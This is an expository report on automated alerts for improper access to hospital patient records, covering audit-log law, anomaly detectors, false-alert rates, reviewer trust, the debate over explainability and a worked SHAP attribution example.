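# Explaining hospital access alerts: clinician trust, SHAP attributions and their misreadings

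## What an access alert is and who has to judge it

An access alert is a notice that one opening of a patient's electronic record looks unusual and that a person should check it. Hospitals need these alerts because staff can open far more records than their work requires, and a few look up relatives, neighbours, colleagues or people in the news. Software scans the hospital's log of who opened which record, picks out openings that break a rule or depart from normal activity, and sends them to a reviewer, usually a privacy or compliance officer, who decides whether the access was improper. Many authors argue that people will act on an alert only if it comes with reasons. One common way to supply them is SHAP, a family of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs.

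The cases behind the alerts can be serious. SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026) reports that 11 NHS staff lost their jobs and 14 others received warnings for unlawfully opening records connected with the Nottingham knife attacks. About 40 staff at a Cambridgeshire hospital opened the records of one seriously injured child without proper justification.

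### Open records and the audit log

A hospital could in principle lock each record to everyone outside the patient's care team, but wrongly refusing access can harm patients. In Siwicki's *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Daniel Fabbri, a Vanderbilt University researcher and founder of the monitoring company Maize Analytics, gives the example of a physician who cannot see a patient's allergies in an emergency and may order a drug to which the patient is allergic. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) lists death among the possible results of blocking legitimate access. Hospitals also often find it infeasible to write and enforce access rules that cover all their work, according to Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). Instead, they log accesses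 and look for misuse afterward.

A "break-glass" control is a middle option between locking a record and leaving it open. Clinicians who try to open a record outside their usual patients must enter a reason in a pop-up before they get access. NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals*, last edited in July 2026 ("IG" is information governance), recommends the control for sensitive records and tells organisations to review each use of it. The pop-up is a mild deterrent, and someone still has to judge afterwards whether the access was appropriate.

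That later judgement starts from the audit log, the record of who opened which patient's file, when, from where, and what they did there. According to the *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, nearly all electronic record systems keep one, and it covers viewing and printing as well as changes to the data. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* prints a sample whose rows contain only a worker's ID, a patient's ID, an action and a time. Worker A saves observations to patient 1's chart at 2:14, then moves through encounters, orders, history and medications until 2:22. Worker B spends eight minutes in patient 2's chart and only views pages: a summary, notes, results, orders. The saved observations suggest that A was looking after patient 1. But the log has no column for the purpose of an access, and B's rows could equally come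 from a doctor preparing for a ward round or a curious colleague.

In the United States the duty to keep and read these logs comes from the Security Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The government's running text of the rule, eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, contains four provisions that bear on access alerts:

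- The hospital must give each user a unique name or number, so that a row in the log points to one person.
- It must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding patient data.
- It must have procedures to "regularly review records of information system activity", and audit logs are the rule's first example of such records.
- It must apply appropriate sanctions to staff who break its security policies.

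None of these is among the rule's "addressable" items, for which a hospital may use an alternative if it documents why the measure is unreasonable. But the rule does not specify what data a log must hold or how often anyone must review it. Each organisation decides both from its own risk analysis, according to commentary on the rule by the US health department, HHS, in a copy hosted by the security company Ordr. The rule's text also does not require software that raises alerts, or require alerts to give reasons.

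HHS proposed a stricter version in January 2025, in the Federal Register's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), but it is not yet law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the department has moved the expected date of the final amendments from May 2026 to July 2027. The audit-control wording in eCFR's *Technical safeguards* was unchanged in July 2026. A different HIPAA rule changed in November 2026. The new rule modifies the privacy standards and takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the US congressional watchdog. The logging and review duties are in the security standards.

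British practice is similar. NHS England says that patient record systems must show who has accessed them, and that an organisation without automatic monitoring should regularly check access reports by hand. It accepts that hand checks can cover only the higher-risk records, because staff open so many each day.

### How software turns accesses into alerts

The simplest detector is a list of rules. NHS England suggests flags for a staff member who opens their own record, or the record of a colleague, a relative, a near neighbour, a well-known person or someone who has died. Other flags depend on counts, such as one employee opening far more records than usual. Some of these rules need data from outside the log. To flag a neighbour's record, for example, the software must compare the employee's home address with the patient's.

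Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, built a rule set for simulated logs from eight hospitals and clinics that share records. It raised an alert if any one of five conditions held:

- the access came more than 14 days after the patient's discharge;
- the user worked for a provider other than the patient's main one, and the log held no referral;
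- someone whose role normally has day shifts opened the record at night;
- the session was extremely long or short;
- the same user returned to the same patient's record in quick succession.

Rules catch only the kinds of access their writer thought of. An unsupervised detector needs neither rules nor past accesses labelled proper or improper, and hospitals seldom have many labelled accesses. It learns what accesses usually look like and scores each one by how far it departs from that. Isolation Forest, which Hoang used alongside the rules, represents each access as a row of numbers, such as the hour, the length of the session and the days since discharge. The algorithm draws a random sample of accesses, picks a feature and a cutting point within its range at random, and divides the sample in two. It keeps dividing each part in the same way until every access is alone or the tree of cuts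 reaches a set depth. An access at three in the morning, forty days after discharge, tends to end up alone after a few cuts because hardly any others resemble it, while a nurse's mid-morning look at a current inpatient resembles many others and takes many cuts to separate.

One tree of random cuts proves little, so the algorithm grows many (Hoang used 100) and averages. If *h* is the average number of cuts that it takes to isolate an access, and *c* is the average to expect for a sample of that size, the anomaly score is

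score = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

For samples of 256 accesses, *c* is about 10.2. An access that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes 5 scores about 0.71. A score of 0.71 means that the access was easy to separate from the rest on the features somebody chose to include, not that there is a 71% chance of wrongdoing.

A score becomes an alert when it passes a threshold that somebody has to set. Hoang gave the algorithm the true share of anomalies in the data, known from the simulation. A hospital does not know that share, so choosing a threshold in effect means deciding how many alerts its staff can check.

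### Unusual and improper

Hospital work routinely produces odd-looking accesses because staff rotate between wards, consultants give opinions on patients they never meet, and on-call doctors work at night. Fabbri told Siwicki that this makes "normal" hard to define. He also pointed to a timing problem, since a doctor may see a patient and write the note 24 hours later. Software that checks the access as it happens finds no sign of the consultation and raises an alert. Checking a day later, when the note is available, reduces false alerts but slows detection. Fabbri has a commercial interest in monitors that search for a care-related reason for each access, an approach known as explanation-based auditing, but late notes are a problem for any detector that runs in real time.

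Improper accesses can look ordinary. A count of accesses would not pick up a receptionist who opens one friend's record on a weekday afternoon. Fabbri also notes that the same employee can be "both good and bad on a single day", so the snooping is mixed in with dozens of proper accesses. Someone who knows the system can click through extra pages to imitate routine work.

The same flag can fit improper or legitimate access. For example, NHS England lists a flag for a patient's record that staff open unusually often. That would fit the Cambridgeshire case, but it would also fit a badly injured patient whom surgeons, intensive-care nurses, radiographers and pharmacists all treat in the same night.

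### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when its target is rare. Suppose staff open records 10,000 times and 5 of those accesses are improper. The detector flags 4 of the 5, but also 1% of the 9,995 proper ones, or about 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Proper | 100 | 9,895 | 9,995 |
| Total | 104 | 9,896 | 10,000 |

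Recall, the share of improper accesses that the detector flags, is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Precision, the share of alerts that are justified, is 4 out of 104, or about 4%. Catching the fifth case would raise precision only to 5 out of 105, or about 5%, because precision here depends mostly on the number of false alerts. For half the alerts to be justified at 80% recall, the detector could flag no more than 4 of the 9,995 proper accesses, or 0.04%.

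The detector is still useful, because a flagged access has a 1 in 26 chance of being improper, compared with 1 in 2,000 for an access picked at random. But a reviewer who dismissed all 104 alerts unread would be right 96% of the time and miss every real case, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a reviewer's work.

The figure of 5 in 10,000 is an illustration, and nobody has a firm one to put in its place. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, calls inappropriate access rare in *Curiosity is not an excuse* (2026). By 12 November it had received over 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations that year, as it announced in *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026). Those are the cases that somebody noticed and reported. Detection often begins with a patient's complaint or a colleague's suspicion, according to the National Data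 Guardian's *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026), and the true scale remains unknown. (The Guardian advises the English health system on confidentiality.)

Simulated logs can hide the problem altogether. In one of Hoang's simulated datasets, 99 of about 500 sessions were anomalies. With the same 80% recall and 1% false-positive rate, the detector from the table would raise about 79 justified alerts and 4 false ones on this dataset, a precision of 95%. Precision is higher only because improper access is 400 times as common as in the table. The best precision reported by Yeng and colleagues, 0.998, also comes from simulated logs and calls for the same caution.

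### The people around an alert

Four people can have a stake in something that hospital staff call an alert, and "clinician trust" means something different for each.

The reviewer has to decide whether the access had a legitimate purpose. HIPAA requires hospitals to name a privacy official (eCFR, *Administrative requirements*), and that official's office often reviews the alerts. NHS England allows a wider choice of reviewers and mentions team managers, system administrators, security staff and information governance teams. A reviewer who trusts the system believes that its alerts are worth the time they take and that the accesses it doesn't flag are mostly harmless.

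A privacy officer rarely knows who was covering which ward on a given night, so they ask the employee's manager. NHS England notes that people who work closely with a team are often best placed to spot unusual activity. The manager may never see the alert's score, but they need to trust that the officer hasn't prejudged the answer and that a simple explanation, such as "she was covering for a colleague", will close the case. The manager's position is awkward because the same guidance has line managers lead any disciplinary process.

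The clinician whose access was flagged makes no decision about the alert but bears its consequences. NHS staff could face criminal prosecution or lose their jobs and professional accreditation, according to SC Media. For these clinicians, trust is about fairness, including whether the hospital will hear an innocent explanation and whether it monitors everyone by the same standard. Hoang therefore recommends telling clinicians what triggers an alert and how to contest one.

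Most research on clinicians and alerts concerns warnings about a patient, for instance that the patient's condition is deteriorating, which go to a doctor or nurse rather than a privacy officer. Some of these warnings also rest on anomaly detection. In *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting*, posted in 2026 but dating from about 2010, Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues looked for unusual treatment decisions in the records of 4,486 patients after heart surgery and had a panel of experts judge the resulting alerts. The method resembles access monitoring, but judging an access alert is a different task. A clinician can examine the patient and often learns within hours whether the warning was right, while a privacy officer has to judge a colleague's purpose and may never learn whether the alert was right.

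For all four, trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system when one cannot check everything it does. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Researchers can observe reliance, but they have to ask people about trust. For example, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, tested whether such logs could show primary care physicians opening and responding to alerts in their electronic inboxes.

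Reviewers' trust in the software often differs from their reliance on it. A reviewer who thinks little of the software may still investigate every alert because hospital policy requires it. Another may think highly of it but leave most alerts unopened for lack of time. The National Data Guardian heard that hospitals do not always have the staff to check what their monitoring software flags. The second reviewer would report more trust in a survey, even though the first would show more reliance in a log of their actions.

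Reliance on a system is appropriate when people follow its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones, so more reliance is not always better. A reviewer who finds the patient's appointment with the flagged doctor and upholds the alert anyway shows automation bias, which means following a system's output despite evidence that should have led them to reject it. Following an access alert can mean opening an inquiry or concluding that a colleague snooped. A reviewer can reasonably open an inquiry for all 104 alerts in the example, but concluding that every alert was a case of snooping would misjudge about 100 people.

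## Why an alert should give reasons, and the case against requiring them

A reviewer can't tell from an anomaly score alone which of the 104 alerts in the example are the 4 justified ones. Facts about the access could help, and so could an explanation of how the model scored it. Suppose a nurse opened a patient's record at 3 a.m., 40 days after the patient went home, and the access scored 0.71. The facts would include which pages the nurse opened, which ward the nurse was working on that night and whether the patient had any later appointment. The explanation might be that the time since discharge raised the score more than the hour did.

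Explaining why a detector flagged an access overlaps with explaining the access itself, because the detector's inputs are facts about the access. But a nurse may share the patient's surname, which matters to the reviewer even if the detector has no data on surnames. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that "explanation" in machine learning usually refers to how a model works rather than how the world works. The reviewer mainly wants to know why the nurse opened the record, which is a question about the world.

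### Five arguments for giving reasons

The simplest argument for giving reasons is that they show the reviewer where to start. The evidence about why someone opened a record is scattered across the patient's chart, the staff rota and the ward manager's memory, and nobody has time to search all of it for every alert. Facts about the access are enough to provide a starting point. A reviewer who reads "forty days after discharge, no appointment on file" can take a specific question to the nurse's manager. An explanation of the model helps the reviewer choose which facts to look at. If a detector uses fifty inputs, knowing which few raised the score spares the reviewer from reading all fifty.

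Fair procedure gives clinicians under suspicion a chance to respond before anyone punishes them, and they can respond only to a specific claim. A nurse who is told "you opened this record at 3:10 on 4 May" might explain that a doctor had phoned about an old blood result, but nobody can answer "your access scored 0.71". The hospital should therefore give the clinician the details of the access.

An alert should also show the clinician the data that the detector used, because the data may be wrong. Rudin describes this problem in COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, and two identical defendants may get different bail decisions by chance. Similarly, an outdated job title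 or a wrong discharge date could trigger an access alert. If the hospital presents the detector's score as evidence of misconduct, the clinician also needs an explanation of the model to challenge it.

Correcting the detector is the only purpose that always requires some understanding of the model. A detector can rely on patterns unrelated to what it is meant to detect, and an accuracy test can miss this if the test data contain the same patterns. People who see which inputs drive the output can notice the mistake and fix it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) gives two medical examples. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. Some models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on markers on the image, such as the letter R beside the patient's right side.

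An access detector could similarly learn to flag agency nurses because few of them appear in the log. But the people who maintain the detector are the ones who need to discover this, and they need to look across many alerts to do so. Finding such flaws is therefore a weak reason to explain every alert to a reviewer who cannot change the model.

Hospitals also have to justify discipline to outsiders. A nurse who loses their job may go to a tribunal or a professional regulator, which will examine the evidence and the procedure. The hospital therefore needs a record of what it found and how it decided. It needs an explanation of the model mainly if someone challenges the choice of whom to investigate, for instance because most of the alerts are about one group of staff. Even then, other documents may be more useful. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence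 explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. It quotes one view that court experts would ask for training, validation and testing records rather than an automatically generated explanation.

The last argument is that an alert achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it, and people do not act on outputs they cannot understand. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, describes missing explanations as one of the main barriers to using AI in clinics. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) lists trust among the benefits people expect from explanations. Abgrall and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of intensive-care professionals either disagreed that AI could reliably support their decisions or were unsure, though they add that wariness of anything new may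 account for some of this.

The claim that people ignore what they cannot understand needs experimental support, and it does not specify what they need to understand. A reviewer who knows nothing about Isolation Forest can still understand that a nurse opened the record of a patient discharged long before. The arguments for giving facts are therefore much stronger than those for explaining the model, and critics of explainability mainly attack the demand for model explanations.

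### Accuracy instead of explanation

Blackman and Veerapen identify the philosopher Alex John London as the figurehead of the opposition. In the 2019 essay they quote, London argues that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is uncertain, and careful trials are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, a plausible theory that trials showed to be false. London argues that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain exposes patients to avoidable harm, and that hospitals should instead test a system on the exact task they want it for.

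This argument depends on being able to measure accuracy, which is hard for access alerts. A privacy office could estimate precision by investigating every alert for a month, but to estimate recall, it would have to find the improper accesses the detector missed. In the earlier example, 1 of the 9,896 unflagged accesses was improper. Investigating 1,000 of them at random would give the office only about a 10% chance of finding it.

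Accuracy figures from other hospitals may not apply locally. Blackman and Veerapen quote a case in which a model for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. A detector that has learned one hospital's shift patterns could fail at another for similar reasons. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem of training data and testing, and that a model with sensible-looking explanations can also fail in a new hospital. They are right, but the hospital still lacks an accuracy figure it can rely on.

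London is also mainly concerned with patient outcomes. *“Just” accuracy?* replies that procedural fairness demands explainability when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce medical resources. Fair procedure matters at least as much when hospitals discipline staff. Abgrall and colleagues describe a study in which the public put accuracy before explainability in medical cases such as stroke diagnosis, but valued explainability more in areas such as criminal justice. A decision about an employee's conduct has more in common with criminal justice than with diagnosis, even when it follows a hospital access alert.

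### The "false hope" of explaining single predictions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, which are the usual hopes for them. They consider rigorous validation a more direct route to these goals. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also cautions against requiring "post hoc" explanations, which a separate method such as SHAP produces after an opaque model has given its output.

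Rudin gives an example of how these explanations can fail. A heat map marks the parts of a photograph that an image classifier used. For one photograph of a dog, the map supporting "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map supporting "transverse flute", so the maps gave no reason to prefer one answer to the other. Similarly, a chart for an access alert may show that the hour of access raised the score, but the reviewer still has to work out whether that hour was suspicious or merely uncommon.

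Ghassemi and colleagues object to explanations of single outputs. Their objection does not count against giving the reviewer the time of the access and the patient's discharge date. It is also weaker against using explanations to look for faults across thousands of alerts, where the developers can test any pattern they find.

### Using an interpretable model from the start

Rudin also opposes post hoc explanations, but argues that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, which need none. An interpretable model has a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the opaque model unnecessary, while one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader doesn't know which.

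Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data are structured and have naturally meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. A three-rule model based only on age and the number of past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* gives the medical example of a stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as a conventional clinical score.

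The proposal suits access logs, which are structured data. Hoang's five-condition rule set is already interpretable, since an alert can name the condition that the access met. But Rudin's comparisons use known outcomes, such as who was re-arrested. Hospitals rarely have enough labelled accesses to learn whether a short rule list misses cases that Isolation Forest would catch.

Blackman and Veerapen object that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable one can equal the best model overall but never beat it. That is correct, but Rudin could still be right that the difference is often negligible. A hospital also chooses among the products on offer, not all possible models.

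Rudin's 90% example doesn't fully apply to SHAP, because SHAP values plus the model's average output always equal the model's exact output for the case. Readers can still misunderstand what each value means.

### When a person makes the decision

Abgrall and colleagues set out both sides and conclude that explainability is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for getting clinicians to accept AI. They recommend that developers tell clinicians what a model is for, which data it was trained on, how well it performed and where it fails. They also warn of a double standard, since clinicians use paracetamol and MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work, and a doctor's decision to admit someone to intensive care can rest partly on intuition. Some authors therefore argue that software's decisions should require no more explanation than people's.

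For access alerts, that comparison favours giving reasons. An alert is like a colleague reporting a suspicion to the privacy office. The officer would ask what the colleague had seen, and would be unlikely to open an inquiry if the colleague could say only that something looked odd. By the same standard, an alert should at least include the details of the access.

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that explanations are not necessary when a person makes the decision. They reject opaque systems that decide on their own, citing fair procedure and European fundamental rights, but they criticise authors who treat every use of opaque AI as automated decision-making. They argue in part that clinicians given AI treatment advice can decide without the AI's explanation if they have other evidence, and cannot assess the explanation if they have no other evidence.

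The dilemma leaves out a common situation in access review, where the evidence exists but the reviewer has not yet looked for it. A note that the patient had no appointment after discharge can prompt a call to the ward, which may settle the case. Human review protects the clinician only if the reviewer has the time and information to reach a judgement. A reviewer who receives only a score and has a minute to consider it may approve or dismiss alerts by habit. In practice, that comes close to the automated decision that Blackman and Veerapen reject.

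### What clinicians say they want

In recent interviews and surveys, doctors and nurses gave their views on AI that helps them treat patients. These studies did not include privacy officers' views on access alerts, so they are only indirect evidence about access review.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. The alerts came from a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will trigger the hospital's early-warning system. Participants valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases and thought junior staff needed them more than senior staff did. Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in vital signs, rather than routine figures such as length of stay. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise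 and optional.

The researchers also tested what happens when explanations disagree. They showed participants two patients for whom the alert had been correct, each with explanations from two methods. Each explanation listed the three factors that had contributed most. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, and none of the second method's factors matched it. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

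The disagreement did not worry the participants much. They planned to assess the patient themselves, and three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said information out of context could be enough to make them less certain.

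Reviewers of access alerts have less reason to be relaxed. Every alert in the exercise was correct, whereas most access alerts are probably false. A privacy officer also has no patient to examine, and where they start the inquiry may depend on whether the explanation ranks the hour or the discharge date first. Twelve participants said they trust a system more when it fits their own thinking. That could mislead a reviewer who already suspects someone, because a false alert can come with an explanation that fits the suspicion.

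Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. All the clinicians rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights, and 79% agreed that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk.

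Darla and colleagues take the gap between 79% and 47% as a sign that trust depends on transparency. The figures cannot establish this, because the two statements are about different things. A clinician could agree that understanding generally increases trust, then learn how a particular system works and trust it less.

"Explanation" also included the evidence behind a recommendation. The team showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts recommending a change of intravenous fluid, and seven preferred a fuller rationale with a link to the supporting study over a short recommendation. The linked study is evidence that the advice works, but it doesn't show how the model assessed the patient. For an access alert, the nearest equivalent would be a record of how often similar alerts were justified.

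Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, using a made-up example with three explanations: a bar chart of SHAP values, a "counterfactual" giving the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the prediction, and a model built from short weighted rules. The interviews suggested that the simplicity people often praise in scores like SHAP's can also make them hard to believe. Interviewees also worried about taking responsibility for decisions, even when they had enough trust in the AI.

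All three studies recorded opinions about prototypes, mock alerts or hypothetical cases. None compared real decisions made with and without explanations, so they cannot show that giving clinicians what they ask for improves their judgement. The participants were also volunteers, who may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. The findings are still useful for design, because staff may avoid a tool they find confusing or intrusive.

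### Legal duties to give reasons

HIPAA does not require alerts to give reasons. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, comes closer, because it requires organisations to inform people about automated decisions, including how they work and what they may lead to. Abgrall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen report the objection that the key wording appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding. The GDPR's main restriction on automated decisions covers only those made without human involvement, so it is a poor fit for an alert that a reviewer properly investigates.

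The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, many of which it lists in Annex III. One entry covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of people at work. A detector that scores how unusual an employee's conduct is, and whose alerts can lead to dismissal, probably fits that description. However, the entry does not mention access monitoring, and a supplier could argue that its product protects patient data and does not evaluate staff.

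The Act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. It does not exempt systems that profile people, and a detector probably does so if it compares employees with their own past behaviour. A simple list of hand-written rules may fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows such rules.

If an access detector is high-risk under the EU AI Act, Article 13 requires its supplier to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Abgrall and colleagues note that the Act sets no specific level of explainability and does not require post hoc explanations.

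Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the high-risk system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation must have based the decision on the system's output, and the decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a reviewer closes an alert about a clinician, the clinician would normally have no such claim. A clinician who lost their job after an alert probably would, although the hospital might argue that it based the dismissal on its own inquiry.

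A hospital could probably meet this duty without a SHAP chart. It could tell the clinician that the detector flagged an access on a given date, that the reviewer found no appointment and spoke to the ward manager, and which findings led to the dismissal. If the score itself counted against the clinician, the hospital would struggle to describe the system's role without explaining what raised the score.

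The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including the monitoring of workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Because Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, clinicians in the EU probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

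## Computing SHAP attributions for an anomaly score

SHAP explains a flagged access's anomaly score by comparing it with the average score of a set of comparison accesses, called the background data. It divides the difference between the two among the detector's inputs, or features, and each feature's share is its attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which is based on a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its players.

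### Scoring a session with features left out

SHAP measures what a feature adds to a score by comparing scores with and without it. But most detectors cannot score an access with a missing value, such as the hour, so SHAP fills the gap with values from the background data and averages the resulting scores. For any set *S* of features, the value function *v*(*S*) is the average score when the features in *S* keep their values from the flagged access and the others come from the background data.

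Take an invented session with three features, all of them true of it:

- M: the user works for a provider other than the patient's own;
- H: the access happened at night;
- D: the access came long after the patient's discharge.

The detector's scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means more unusual. To calculate *v*(M), the software changes each background session's provider feature to match the flagged session, leaves the hour and discharge date unchanged, and scores the result. *v*(M) is the average of these scores. Suppose it is 0.30. If the software changes nothing, it gets the average score of the background sessions, here 0.10. If it changes all three features, every background session becomes a copy of the flagged one, so *v*(M, H, D) is the flagged session's own score, 0.80.

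| Features taken from the flagged session | Average score *v* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| M | 0.30 |
| H | 0.20 |
| D | 0.15 |
| M and H | 0.60 |
| M and D | 0.40 |
| H and D | 0.25 |
| M, H and D | 0.80 |

### The Shapley formula

The attributions must add up to 0.70, the difference between the baseline of 0.10 and the score of 0.80. But a feature's effect depends on which features the software has already added. M raises the average score by 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and by 0.55 if it comes last (from 0.25 to 0.80), because this detector treats an outside user as much more unusual at night.

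Neither figure is a better measure of M's true effect. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every possible order of adding the features.

| Order | M adds | H adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, H, D | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| M, D, H | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| H, M, D | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| H, D, M | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| D, M, H | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| D, H, M | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
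| Average | 0.358 | 0.233 | 0.108 |

The three averages are the SHAP attributions, and apart from rounding they sum to 0.70. About half of the rise above the baseline goes to M, a third to H and the rest to D.

The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For a detector with *d* features, the attribution of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

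where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The second bracket is what *i* adds to *S*. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For M, the empty set has a weight of 1/3, H alone 1/6, D alone 1/6, and H and D together 1/3. The attribution is therefore 0.20/3 + 0.40/6 + 0.25/6 + 0.55/3, or 0.358.

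Shapley values have three properties that make them attractive as a way of sharing out a score:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the score and the baseline.
- Symmetry: if two features add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them, they get equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.

Other rules for dividing a score among features also have these properties. Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list, which includes efficiency (they call it local accuracy) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of features, that feature's attribution must not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values meet all the requirements on their list.

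People often cite that proof as the reason for choosing SHAP over its rivals, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that the result holds only after somebody has fixed the value function. The proof shows how to get from the eight values in the first table to the three attributions, but not that those eight values were the right ones to calculate.

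### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Computing exact attributions for three features takes eight averages, one for each set of features. The number doubles with every extra feature, so ten features take 1,024 averages and fifty take about a quadrillion. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed KernelSHAP, which estimates the attributions from a sample of the sets. It works with any model because it uses only the model's inputs and scores.

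KernelSHAP estimates *v* for each sampled set as the baseline plus the unknown attributions of the features in that set. It calculates *v* for the sampled sets, then finds the attributions whose sums come closest to those values. This is a linear regression with the constraint that the baseline plus the attributions of all the features must equal the flagged access's score. The regression gives the most weight to very small and very large sets, in which the effect of a single feature is easiest to isolate. With ten features, a set of one gets 70 times the weight of a set of five.

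KernelSHAP differs in its weights from LIME, an older method that also fits a simple model around one prediction. LIME uses weights chosen by rule of thumb, while Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the regression return Shapley values.

In the invented session, the regression returns the same attributions as the table of orders, 0.358, 0.233 and 0.108, but its fit is far from perfect. If all we know about the session is that it comes from another provider, adding that feature's attribution to the baseline gives 0.10 + 0.358 = 0.458, while the detector's average is 0.30. SHAP guarantees an exact total only for the baseline and the complete session.

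KernelSHAP is slow because it runs the detector many times for each explanation. With 2,000 sampled sets and 200 background sessions, it would run the detector 400,000 times to explain one alert. A second run can produce slightly different attributions because it samples different sets. The attributions still add up to the same total, but two features with similar attributions could swap ranks.

For models made of decision trees, which include Isolation Forest, a method called TreeSHAP is faster and exact. Software could already explain such models with a technique called Saabas, after its inventor. It follows a case down each tree and credits every change in the average output to the feature at that cut. It therefore uses only one order of features, the order in which the tree tests them. In the invented session, D would get 0.20 if the tree tested it last and 0.05 if it tested it first.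 Lundberg, Erion and Lee objected in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) that Saabas breaks the consistency requirement, and argued for SHAP values instead. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues set out the full TreeSHAP algorithm in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019).

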